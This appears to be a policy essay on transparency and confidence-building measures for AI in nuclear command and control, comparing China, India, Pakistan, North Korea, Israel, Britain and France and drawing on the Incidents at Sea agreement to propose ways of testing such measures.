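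The scholars were writing about warheads, but similar reasoning applies to command links, meaning the posts, cables and transmitters that carry a launch order. Suppose a link has a 70% chance of surviving an attack if the attacker doesn't know where it is, and a 20% chance if the attacker does. The state can retaliate if at least one link survives.

| Number of links | Chance that one survives, locations secret | Chance that one survives, locations disclosed |
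|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 49% |
| 15 | Over 99.9% | 96% |

The same disclosure costs the smaller state 48 percentage points and the larger one less than four.

Even the number of links can be sensitive. Suppose an attacker has found three links and has an 80% chance of destroying each. If it knows there are only three, it has a 51% chance of destroying all the state's links. If it thinks there is an even chance of a fourth link that it hasn't found, and so can't attack, the figure falls to 26%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation only holds if links fail independently, which would not be true of two transmitters on the same power supply.

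Secrecy also protects less than it used to. In 2010 local media in the Chinese city of Shaoguan reported that municipal leaders had visited a newly arrived army unit, number 96166. Foreign analysts already knew that number belonged to a missile brigade, so they learned where the brigade had moved. Commercial satellite images have exposed much more since then. The Diplomat's *China's Concerns About Nuclear Escalation and the Way Forward* (2023) lists space-based surveillance among the reasons China's arsenal is under growing threat. A government could conclude that it has little left to hide, or that it must guard its remaining secrets more closely. China's continued secrecy suggests Beijing has concluded the latter.

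### Which facts help an attacker

The argument for secrecy is much stronger for some facts about nuclear command than for others.

| Fact | What an attacker could do with it | Could a small state disclose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number, location and frequencies of command links | Plan to destroy or jam them all | No |
| Minutes needed to send an order | Work out how fast a strike must be | No |
| What happens if the leader does not respond | Learn whether killing the leader would prevent retaliation | Only if retaliation would follow anyway |
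| Who approves an order | Learn whom to kill or cut off | In general terms, without wartime locations |
| Whether software can create an order | Nothing | Yes |
| Whether officers read the sensors before they see a program's estimate | Very little | Yes |
| How the state tests its warning software | Little, if the state withholds the results | Yes |

Disclosing an approval rule can therefore help an attacker. If one particular person must approve every launch, the attacker learns whom to target. A rule that two officers must confirm every warning reveals almost nothing useful. China has already disclosed a rule of the first kind. In its 2025 white paper on arms control, the government writes that nuclear units strictly follow the orders of the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces. Any attacker would have guessed this, so the disclosure did China little harm. Publishing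 a list of the bunkers that the commission's members would use in wartime would do it great harm.

A state with a small arsenal has a harder time saying what happens if nobody acts. Washington would be most reassured to hear that nothing launches until a person gives an order. But if the state has only three command links, an attacker could conclude from the same answer that it might be worth trying to kill that person. The state could avoid this problem by promising only that, before any warhead has landed, no program can launch a weapon and a missed deadline cannot cause a launch. That would cover false alarms, the main danger from AI in warning systems, and reveal nothing about how the state would retaliate after a real attack.

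### What China says about transparency

In its white paper, the Chinese government writes that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and take account of each country's security. It considers "transparency in intentions and policies" the most useful kind at present. It calls its promise never to use nuclear weapons first and its strategy of self-defence the most practical transparency measure. The paper's section on nuclear arms control does not mention AI.

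Chinese scholars put intentions ahead of numbers of weapons because, they argue, countries that aren't hostile have little reason to worry about each other's arsenals. The United States, for example, worries about North Korea's weapons but not Britain's. Western scholars reply that armed forces change slowly, while intentions can change quickly and governments can misrepresent them.

This reply is convincing about missiles but less so about software. A government can change its software as quickly as its intentions, and a rival can't photograph either. Washington might therefore learn nearly as much about AI in nuclear command from a Chinese policy statement as from a description of the equipment, although China could make the statement without proving it or being bound by it.

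China's preferred measure is a mutual promise of no first use. It sent the other four nuclear-weapon states a draft treaty on this in January 1994 and raised the idea again in a working paper in July 2024. ECFR notes that critics have called the proposal unenforceable and potentially counterproductive. It is still somewhat relevant to automation, because a state that always waits for a nuclear explosion before launching doesn't need software that helps it launch within minutes of a warning.

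It isn't clear that China would wait for a detonation before launching. In the white paper, the government lists early warning, command and control, and "rapid response" among the capabilities it is improving. It could argue that launching on warning is consistent with no first use, since the enemy would have fired first. But if the alarm were false, China would have used nuclear weapons first without meaning to. Beijing could say whether its promise means waiting for a detonation. This would be a statement about intentions, the kind it prefers. But if it promised to wait, an attacker would know that China's silo missiles would still be in the ground when the attacker's warheads arrived.

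China also insists that the larger powers go first. Peng Qingyuan, a Chinese legislator, told an international meeting of parliamentarians in 1993 that the countries with the largest and most advanced arsenals should be the first to disclose their weapons and deployments. Lo reported in *American hostility means China can't come clean* that Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the foreign ministry, in 2020 blamed America's "hostile policies" for China's need to keep some ambiguity about its arsenal. Xi made the same point about the size of the arsenals to Trump in September 2026, according to an American official.

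The white paper's demand is mainly for disarmament. It calls on the largest nuclear powers to make deep cuts and on the others to join negotiations "when conditions are ripe". The government does not promise to disclose more about its own forces if Washington does so first. A University of Technology Sydney analysis of the white paper (UTS, 2025) finds that Beijing is mainly concerned with evening out its deterrence relationship with the United States. The demand for cuts fits that reading, since cuts, unlike disclosure, would bring the two arsenals closer in size.

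### Where China's distrust comes from

Wu gives a historical explanation. American nuclear threats during the Korean War helped persuade China's leaders to seek the bomb in 1955. In 1963, while China was still developing it, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States tried to bring China into a treaty limiting nuclear tests. Beijing called the treaty a "big fraud" (Rust, 2025, *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?*). China did sign a complete test ban in 1996. By then it had conducted 45 tests and the United States 1,050, so the ban locked in the American lead in experience.

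In *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*, Wu (2025) concludes from this history that Chinese officials see arms control as a tool the superpowers use to restrain China. They therefore put the ability to retaliate ahead of reassuring others and keep a high level of secrecy.

Some Chinese scholars also distrust the demand for openness. Xu Hui and Han Xiaofeng argue that Washington gains most when it asks for disclosures a rival will refuse, because it can then use the refusal to discredit and contain that rival. Guo Rui found that Western media were more willing to acknowledge China's growing openness about defence when their home countries were on friendlier terms with Beijing. If that is right, Chinese officials have little reason to expect credit for disclosing more.

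Survivability doesn't explain all of China's behaviour. American and Chinese officials discussed arms control in November 2023, and Beijing later suspended the talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. Those sales didn't affect how many Chinese missiles would survive an attack, so Beijing was also using the talks as leverage. Its secrecy is also inconsistent. It displays new missiles at military parades, and between 2005 and 2011 it let senior Americans, including the defence secretaries Donald Rumsfeld and Robert Gates, visit the headquarters of its missile force.

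Views within China also differ. Yang Chengjun, one of the scholars in Wu's 2016 chapter, thinks that excessive secrecy shows a lack of confidence, and Fan Jishe suggested a white paper on nuclear policy. Wu now thinks that China should put more weight on reducing risks, because its stockpile grew from around 260 warheads in 2015 to 600 in 2025. A government that trusts its forces to survive an attack can reveal more safely.

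This prediction is plausible, but there isn't much evidence for it yet. The white paper came out two months after Wu's article and repeated most of the old positions. Wu also says the change depends partly on Washington, which he thinks should accept that each country can destroy the other and should restrain its own offensive and defensive weapons. He acknowledges that American policy is instead moving towards more warheads and a larger missile defence.

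### The reported site visits

CNN reported in October 2026, citing one unnamed source, that Chinese officials were the first to raise the idea of reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. The source added that Washington would be open to discussing test sites as well as laboratories. The conversations were informal and mostly took place on the sidelines of P5 meetings.

China's denial, as the Arms Control Association reports it, covers only the proposal, so people may still have discussed the idea. One side may have mistaken a tentative question for an offer.

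Former American officials told CNN that Beijing might have suggested the visits to improve the mood before a summit. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said that China has treated nuclear talks as a way to win concessions on Taiwan, but he still called the visits "a potential glimmer of hope". Paul Dean, a former arms control official now at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, said they would be extremely valuable.

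Visits to laboratories would reveal little about AI in nuclear command, because the laboratories design warheads and do not run warning centres. But they would give the two governments practice in deciding what a visitor may see, which officers would also need to do for a briefing on warning software. However, Wu's 2016 account lists no further visits to the missile force headquarters after 2011, so a few successful visits may not lead to regular ones.

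### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan also worry about losing their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, yet every January since 1992 they have told each other where their nuclear facilities are. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood 2024) cites estimates that each country had about 170 warheads in 2024.

India and Pakistan's agreement not to target each other's nuclear installations grew out of the 1981 Israeli air strike that destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor. Pakistan then received intelligence that India might do the same to its uranium enrichment plants. At a meeting in Vienna in 1983, Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart that Pakistan would respond by striking nuclear facilities in Mumbai. Rajiv Gandhi and Zia-ul-Haq publicly promised in December 1985 not to target each other's installations,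 and their governments signed the agreement three years later. During the talks, Pakistan wanted a clause on regular contacts. India called it redundant and worried that Pakistan would use it to introduce inspections.

Under their non-attack agreement, India and Pakistan give each other the latitude and longitude of their reactors, their enrichment, reprocessing and fuel plants, and their stores of radioactive material. They don't have to describe what happens there, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*. Mehmood notes that the lists don't separate peaceful sites from military ones.

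India and Pakistan have kept exchanging lists of their nuclear installations even in bad years. In April 2025, after a terrorist attack in Pahalgam, India suspended a treaty on sharing river water. Pakistan claimed the right to suspend all its agreements with India, ThePrint reported. The two countries then fought for four days. They still exchanged the lists as usual on 1 January 2026, according to *Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear Installations and Facilities* (2026) from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It was the 35th consecutive exchange, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026).

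One critic told Mehmood that the lists could help an aggressor plan a surprise attack, but Mehmood finds that they do not make either side dangerously vulnerable. He is probably right, because reactors are large, stationary and hard to hide from a neighbour. The lists would be much more dangerous if they included command posts, which the agreement's definition of a nuclear installation does not mention. The agreement is therefore no precedent for disclosing command links, but it does show that rivals can keep up a small, fixed routine through a crisis when each discloses only what the other could find out anyway.

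Attempts to widen India and Pakistan's agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations have failed. India has proposed adding civilian and economic targets, and Pakistan has refused. Mehmood warns that a much broader agreement would upset the balance between reassurance and deterrence that makes the present one acceptable to both countries, and the Stanley Center's *Through the Sands of Time* (2024) also urges caution. Mehmood suggests adding a joint commission to handle disputes and a separate ban on cyberattacks against nuclear installations. India and Pakistan could extend such a ban to command networks without telling each other where the networks are.

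India has another reason for caution because it also has to deter China, and anything it told Pakistan about its command system might reach China. However, *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, finds little sign that India will automate its nuclear command soon. If that is right, India could announce that no learned model takes part in its nuclear warning or command. An attacker would gain little from that, and Pakistan would have less reason to hurry with its own automation.

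### Israel and North Korea

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. Its officials have said for decades that Israel will not be the first to introduce them to the Middle East. Israel would be admitting that the weapons exist if it said who controls them, so it cannot make the usual declaration on human control without giving up this policy. It could instead make a promise about all its weapons, for example that no software may order a strike by a long-range missile. But Israel has less need than India or China to reassure others, because none of its neighbours has a nuclear force whose warning crews might misread its actions.

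North Korea has written its threat of automatic retaliation into law. Its September 2022 law on nuclear forces, in the English text published by the state news agency KCNA, gives Kim Jong Un all the decisive powers over nuclear weapons. The same article provides that if an attack by hostile forces puts the command system in danger, a strike will follow "automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance.

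As with Perimeter, "automatically" in North Korea's law could describe a machine or a standing order that officers must carry out. The law mentions no machinery, and there is no public evidence that North Korea has built any. A standing order is the simpler explanation for a country with a small arsenal and a leader who fears assassination.

The trigger in North Korea's law is more worrying than Perimeter's because it requires only an attack that endangers the command system, not a nuclear explosion. Such an attack could be a conventional air raid or even a cyberattack. An officer who lost contact with Pyongyang during a crisis might have to decide whether a broken cable counted as an attack on the command system.

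North Korea's openness and China's secrecy make sense for the same reason, since both states want an enemy to expect retaliation. North Korea could make its retaliation law less dangerous by stating that a person must confirm that an enemy has attacked before anything launches. An enemy would still expect retaliation, but a technical fault alone could not trigger a launch.

### Britain and France

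Britain and France publicly describe some of their command arrangements, such as the British prime minister's letters to submarine commanders and the French legal rules on government control. They say much less about software. Saltini found little public information about AI in the nuclear systems of any P5 state except the United States.

Britain and France would lose less than China by disclosing more. They depend mainly on submarines, which survive by staying hidden, and describing how officers check a warning would not help an enemy find them. Britain may need US agreement, though, because some of its warning data comes from American sensors.

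ECFR reports that France and the United Kingdom have been reluctant to join nuclear talks outside the P5 process, mainly because their arsenals are comparatively small. But Russian officials have pushed to include them in any multilateral arms control. China's force is on course to become far larger than either of theirs, even after the increases both have announced. France and the United Kingdom could therefore soon make the same demand of China that China makes of the United States.

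### How far each measure could go with each state

The table ranks five kinds of measure for each state, from 1 (could achieve the most) to 5 (would probably achieve the least). The rankings are judgements based on what each government has said and done.

| State | Unilateral statements | Notices | Exchanges of method without data | Talks in which larger powers disclose first | Private briefings |
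|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| India | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Pakistan | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Israel | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| North Korea | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Britain | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| France | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

States that already make statements could start by adding detail to them, which they can do with little effort. China could specify which weapons it means by the "relevant weapons systems" it has promised to keep under human control, and North Korea could clarify one word of its nuclear law.

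Notices work best between India and Pakistan, which already use fixed forms for their missile test notices and for the lists of nuclear installations they exchange each January. Britain and France announce their launches voluntarily through the Hague Code of Conduct. China treats launch notices as a favour, and reporting a false alarm would also reveal a fault in its systems. Israel could announce a missile test without disclosing anything about warheads.

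Exchanging methods avoids most of the risk that transparency poses to the survivability of small arsenals. Israel has long experience in warning of conventional missile attacks and could discuss it without mentioning nuclear weapons. Chinese officials have attended talks on fail-safe reviews, and British officials have been more open to the subject than French ones.

Talks that require the larger powers to disclose first are only the fourth-ranked option for China, although China demands that they go first. Beijing would probably attend, but it hasn't promised to disclose anything in return. If larger powers must go first, Pakistan could also wait for India, India for China, and China for the United States. North Korea would be more eager than China to take part, since such talks would treat it as an established nuclear power.

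Four of the seven states rank private briefings last, and only France ranks them as high as third. This is unfortunate, because a good briefing can reassure a rival far more than a declaration can. France and Britain do better on briefings because they already explain their doctrines in the P5 process.

### An unequal exchange

One way around China's objection would be for the two sides to disclose different amounts. The United States could answer all ten questions on the sample list for expert talks, in writing and in advance, since much of the material is already public. In the first year China would answer four:

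- whether officers see evidence from two kinds of sensor before they see any software's estimate;
- who tests the warning software, and whether they can keep it out of service;
- whether drills include false alarms;
- which of these answers have changed since the last meeting.

China would not disclose its approvals, timings, fallback procedures, or what happens if nobody acts. Its four answers would still cover much of what American planners need to know about the risk of a false alarm. Members of Congress would probably call the exchange unfair, and they would have a point if China were still giving only the same four answers after five years.

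The exchange might also address the wrong fear. According to Wu, China's nuclear establishment worries about whether its weapons will survive American strikes and missile defences. In a comparison by Saltini, reproduced by ORF, American discussion of AI in nuclear forces highlights better targeting as well as better warning. An American account of how carefully crews check an alarm would not reassure a Chinese general who expects AI to find his mobile launchers. Washington won't reveal how well it can track them, because that would help China hide them. It could promise that no software will aim a nuclear weapon at a moving launcher without a person's approval, but China still wouldn't know whether its launchers could stay hidden.

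## Keeping measures alive and testing whether they work

An exchange in which China answers four questions a year would be easy to start, because neither side would have to dismantle anything or admit inspectors, but it would also be easy to end. According to War on the Rocks, states can abandon confidence-building measures fairly easily because they are voluntary, and since 2020 the United States, Russia and China have each stopped taking part in at least one. However, a routine that the American and Soviet navies began in 1972 outlasted the Soviet Union.

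### Four measures that stopped

The Vienna Document is a political agreement among the 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). They exchange data on their armed forces every December, give notice of large exercises and accept visits to check the data. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023), Russia suspended the visits in early January 2022, about seven weeks before it invaded Ukraine. In 2023 it withheld the data too, though it said it was not renouncing its obligations.

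The Arms Control Association's *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* (2023) dates Russia's letter refusing the exchange to January 2022, but the letter refers to later events, so it must be from January 2023. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kremlin refuses to disclose military data to OSCE members* (2023) reports that the letter blamed the Czech Republic for suspending its commitments towards Russia, and Ukraine for refusing to take part. A Russian diplomat also told TASS that Ukraine's military might use the data. In March 2023 the OSCE's security forum cancelled a session on "regional mechanisms for building trust" because its members could not agree on who should speak. Gavrilov (2023) complained about this on Russia's behalf in *Statement by Mr. Konstantin Gavrilov*.

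The Open Skies Treaty, in force from 2002, let its members fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over one another's territory. The United States accused Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and elsewhere, and left in November 2020. Russia left in December 2021, after arguing that US allies might still pass the photographs to the United States.

In March 2023, Russia and the United States stopped sharing data under New START, weeks after Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. "There will be no notifications at all," said Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *START treaty*. The Associated Press' *Russia stops sharing missile test info with U.S., opens drills* (2023) took this to include notices of missile tests, but Russia says it has kept sending those under a separate 1988 agreement.

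Beijing and Washington had held only one round of arms-control talks when Beijing suspended them over Taiwan in July 2024. The United States had pressed for more transparency but reportedly made little progress, according to ECFR, so China was not receiving any notices or data that it would lose by stopping.

*Confidence-building measures* (Ling 2012), a Stanford dissertation, helps explain why Russia stopped some exchanges and kept others. In its model, notification depends on how a state's potential gain from exploiting the arrangement compares with the harm an accident would do. By 2023, data on Russian army units could help an enemy on the battlefield, and withholding it was unlikely to cause an accident. Withholding a launch notice, however, could lead American crews to misread a Russian test, which would endanger Russia itself.

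The same reasoning applies to proposals for AI. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) suggests an agreement inspired by the Vienna Document, with voluntary exchanges on human control, notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems, and procedures for reporting AI incidents. The exercise notices would probably last longest, because they protect the sender from having its activity misread. States would find it easier to drop the exchanges on human control during a dispute.

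### Why the two navies kept meeting

In the 1960s American and Soviet ships and aircraft regularly harassed each other. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber made several low passes over the carrier *Essex*, then crashed into the sea, killing its crew. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement four years later. Its main rules require ships to keep clear of each other and forbid them to simulate attacks, shine lights onto the other's bridge, or hinder a carrier that is launching aircraft (Pedrozo 2012, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*). Moscow wanted fixed minimum distances, but Washington insisted on general rules, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

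Officers from both navies meet to review violations, in principle every year. Each side sends its complaints to the other's naval attaché well beforehand, so that the accused navy can investigate. Chai (2003), in *Application of INCSEA Principles to the Taiwan Strait*, gives several reasons why this lasted:

- Warships are few and expensive, so neither navy wanted a collision.
- The rules were simple enough to turn into operating instructions.
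- Sailors and naval aviators negotiated the agreement and ran the reviews.
- The meetings were private, so nobody had an audience to posture for.
- Photographs and navigation logs could show who was at fault.

The Soviet navy also had its own reason to protect the agreement. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) cites a former American delegate who said that Soviet naval officers valued it partly because dealing directly with the US Navy set them apart from the other Soviet services.

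The head of the US Navy considered postponing the May 1980 IncSea review. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan the previous December, and in April the United States accused Soviet forces of six violations in eight days around the landing ship *Harlan County*. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) recounts that a Pentagon legal adviser argued against postponement because Moscow might then call the agreement broken and demand to renegotiate it, and because the review was the right place to seek redress. The Americans went to Moscow but declined the lavish entertainment outside the capital. This offended their hosts, who kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

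Cancelling the entertainment let Washington show its anger and still hold the meeting. Talks on AI could include events such as a dinner or a joint press conference, which an angry government could cancel instead of the talks.

In 1983, after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner, their ships harassed the American and Japanese recovery effort. The United States protested through the agreement, and the harassment stopped, according to the admiral who then commanded the US Pacific Fleet.

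The routine has had gaps, some several years long. The pandemic prevented a review in 2020, and the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) describes the next one. Neither navy seems to have announced a review since.

### Counting the incidents

The usual evidence that the agreement worked is a fall in the number of incidents. Chai reports more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s. Navy Secretary John Lehman counted only about 40 potentially dangerous ones between June 1982 and June 1983, and credited the agreement. Pedrozo gives the same two figures but dates the fall to two years after the agreement took effect. Chai's dates are probably right, since he cites press reports of Lehman's remarks from 1984.

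The comparison is weaker than it looks. "Serious" and "potentially dangerous" may not mean the same thing, and Lehman ran one of the two navies whose agreement he was praising. These accounts also don't give the number of times the ships met. If there were 1,000 close encounters a year in the 1960s and 400 in 1982–83, a drop from 100 incidents to 40 would leave the rate per encounter unchanged. The end of the Vietnam War may have reduced encounters. Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, suggests that contact then increased again as American strategy changed, so the rate per encounter could have fallen by more than the totals did.

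Winkler's later book gives a very different count. According to Bogart (2018), in *Book Review*, it lists over 300 reportable incidents with the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies since 1972, or about seven a year. The count therefore depends heavily on how an incident is defined. Ling's dissertation contains the first quantitative test of whether the agreement reduced dangerous incidents, so for forty years the agreement's reputation rested on rough counts and the testimony of the officers involved.

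Some of that testimony is more convincing than the totals because it links a complaint to a change in behavior. Lehman said in 1983 that when a pattern of Soviet harassment appeared, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". The Americans in turn changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers. This account still comes from a participant, but a rival could have checked it at sea.

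The agreement did not prevent deliberate provocation. In 1988, Soviet warships rammed two American ships in the Black Sea in a dispute over territorial waters. Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief* (2016) reports that Russian jets flew within an estimated 30 feet of the destroyer *Donald Cook* in April 2016, and that the two countries reaffirmed the agreement two months later.

The 1972 agreement also hasn't transferred easily to China. A 1998 maritime agreement between Washington and Beijing borrowed many of its provisions but left out the signalling system, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, and three years later an American plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. Pedrozo opposes copying the whole agreement, partly because most of the Chinese harassment came from fishing boats and civilian agencies that a deal between navies wouldn't cover. An AI agreement between two militaries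 would likewise not cover a company's program that strayed into a command network.

### What wider studies can show

The University of Tübingen's *Dataset on Confidence-Building Measures* covers 303 treaties and international organisations involving rival states between 1945 and 2006. It rates each on a five-point scale of *expected* effectiveness, based on passages from the documents. The data can show how ambitious rivals' agreements were, but a high score doesn't mean anyone kept the agreement or that it prevented a crisis.

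The Observer Research Foundation's *Confidence Building Measures And Norm Diffusion In South Asia* (2021) lists three obstacles to measuring the effects of confidence-building measures: separating a measure's effects from those of other changes, knowing what would have happened without it, and defining stability. The first two are hard to overcome because rivals often sign agreements when relations are already improving. The Incidents at Sea Agreement, for example, was signed at a summit meant to ease tensions.

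Hughes (2021), in *Undermining a measure of confidence*, studied how NATO responded to Soviet and Russian exercises from 1980 to 2017. He found that perceived breaches of the rules on notifying and observing exercises alarmed NATO more consistently than the size or make-up of the exercises did. According to a 1984 NATO record he cites, Moscow had properly announced an exercise of 60,000 troops but invited no Western observers. His study does not show whether the breaches were a reliable sign of hostile plans.

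No one seems to have published an experiment on whether a promise of human control over nuclear weapons reassures a rival's officials. One would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could give 300 retired officers the same description of a rival's new warning software. A third would read nothing else, a third would also read a public promise of human control, and a third would read the promise and a summary of a private briefing. All would estimate the chance that the rival could launch automatically. The results could replace some of the invented probabilities in the earlier example about denials and briefings. But officers filling in a questionnaire risk nothing if they are wrong, and few Russian or Chinese officers would be free to take part.

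### A test for an AI measure

Bad outcomes from AI in nuclear command are too rare for counting them to show whether a measure works. If two warning centres averaged one dangerous misunderstanding a year and a new measure halved that rate, they would expect five misunderstandings over ten years instead of ten. If the measure had no effect, there would still be about a 7% chance of five or fewer. Officials would need a decade to learn what the navies could see in a year or two, and by then the software would have changed many times.

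They could instead look at how each side uses the measure.

| What to look at | Sign that it works | Sign that it is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | They become more specific, and each side corrects its own mistakes | The same sentences come back every year |
| Notices | They arrive after embarrassing events, before the rival asks | They arrive only for planned exercises |
| Complaints | A practice that worried the other side stops | Both sides repeat the same complaints |
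| Bad relations | The meeting goes ahead, perhaps without the dinner | It is the first thing a government cancels |
| False alarms | A crew doubts a warning because of something it learned through the measure | The crews have never heard of the measure |

Officials can use the European Leadership Network's account of human control to judge whether a state's answer is specific. Under that account, leaders must at minimum know when AI produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence levels, and have the authority and time to disregard it. A state that repeats its promise of human control but can't say how a leader would learn that an assessment came from AI has not given a specific answer.

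Notices of routine events need to be scored separately from notices of dangerous incidents. Suppose state B announces 18 of its 20 planned exercises but explains only one of the five false alerts that led it to move forces. Its overall reporting rate is 19 of 25, or 76%, which looks respectable, but it has reported only 20% of the events that a rival most needs to understand. State A can calculate these rates only from events it can observe, so they would leave out any false alerts that B handled quietly.

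A false alarm that officers resolved using the measure would be the best evidence that it works, but both governments would probably keep the incident secret. They may also wait years for one, as the joint shifts in Colorado showed. Drills could provide some of the missing evidence. Each side could send the other a mock alert on an unannounced day and time the reply. That would show that the channel works and that someone is allowed to reply, but not whether a frightened leader would believe the reply.

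### False comfort and missed meetings

A state could use a confidence-building measure to hide preparations for an attack. In February 2022 Russia and Belarus held a large, announced exercise in Belarus, which gave Russian troops an explanation for being there. Officials said the troops would go home afterwards, but four days after the exercise was due to end, Russian forces invaded Ukraine, some of them from Belarus.

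As with expert talks, a departure from an agreed routine can still warn a rival, but the warning is weaker if states often abandon routines for other reasons. Suppose A thinks there is a 2% chance that B is preparing something dangerous, and that B would skip the annual meeting 60% of the time if it were.

| How often an innocent B skips | A's estimate after B skips | A's estimate after B attends |
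|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | About 11% | About 0.9% |
| 40% of the time | About 3% | About 1.3% |

B's absence from a meeting is a useful warning to A if B almost always attends, but it means very little if B often cancels over unrelated quarrels. In both cases, B's attendance is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong, so A should never reduce its monitoring because the meetings are going well.

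China suspended talks in 2024 because of a dispute over Taiwan, which is an example of the second row. If Beijing suspended an AI exchange in the same way, Washington could not tell a protest from a change in how China runs its warning system. Missed meetings can also have ordinary causes, such as a pandemic or a security office that is slow to clear the answers. The two sides could agree that whoever cancels must give a reason and a new date within a week. A dishonest government could invent a reason, but it would have to give another if it missed the new date.
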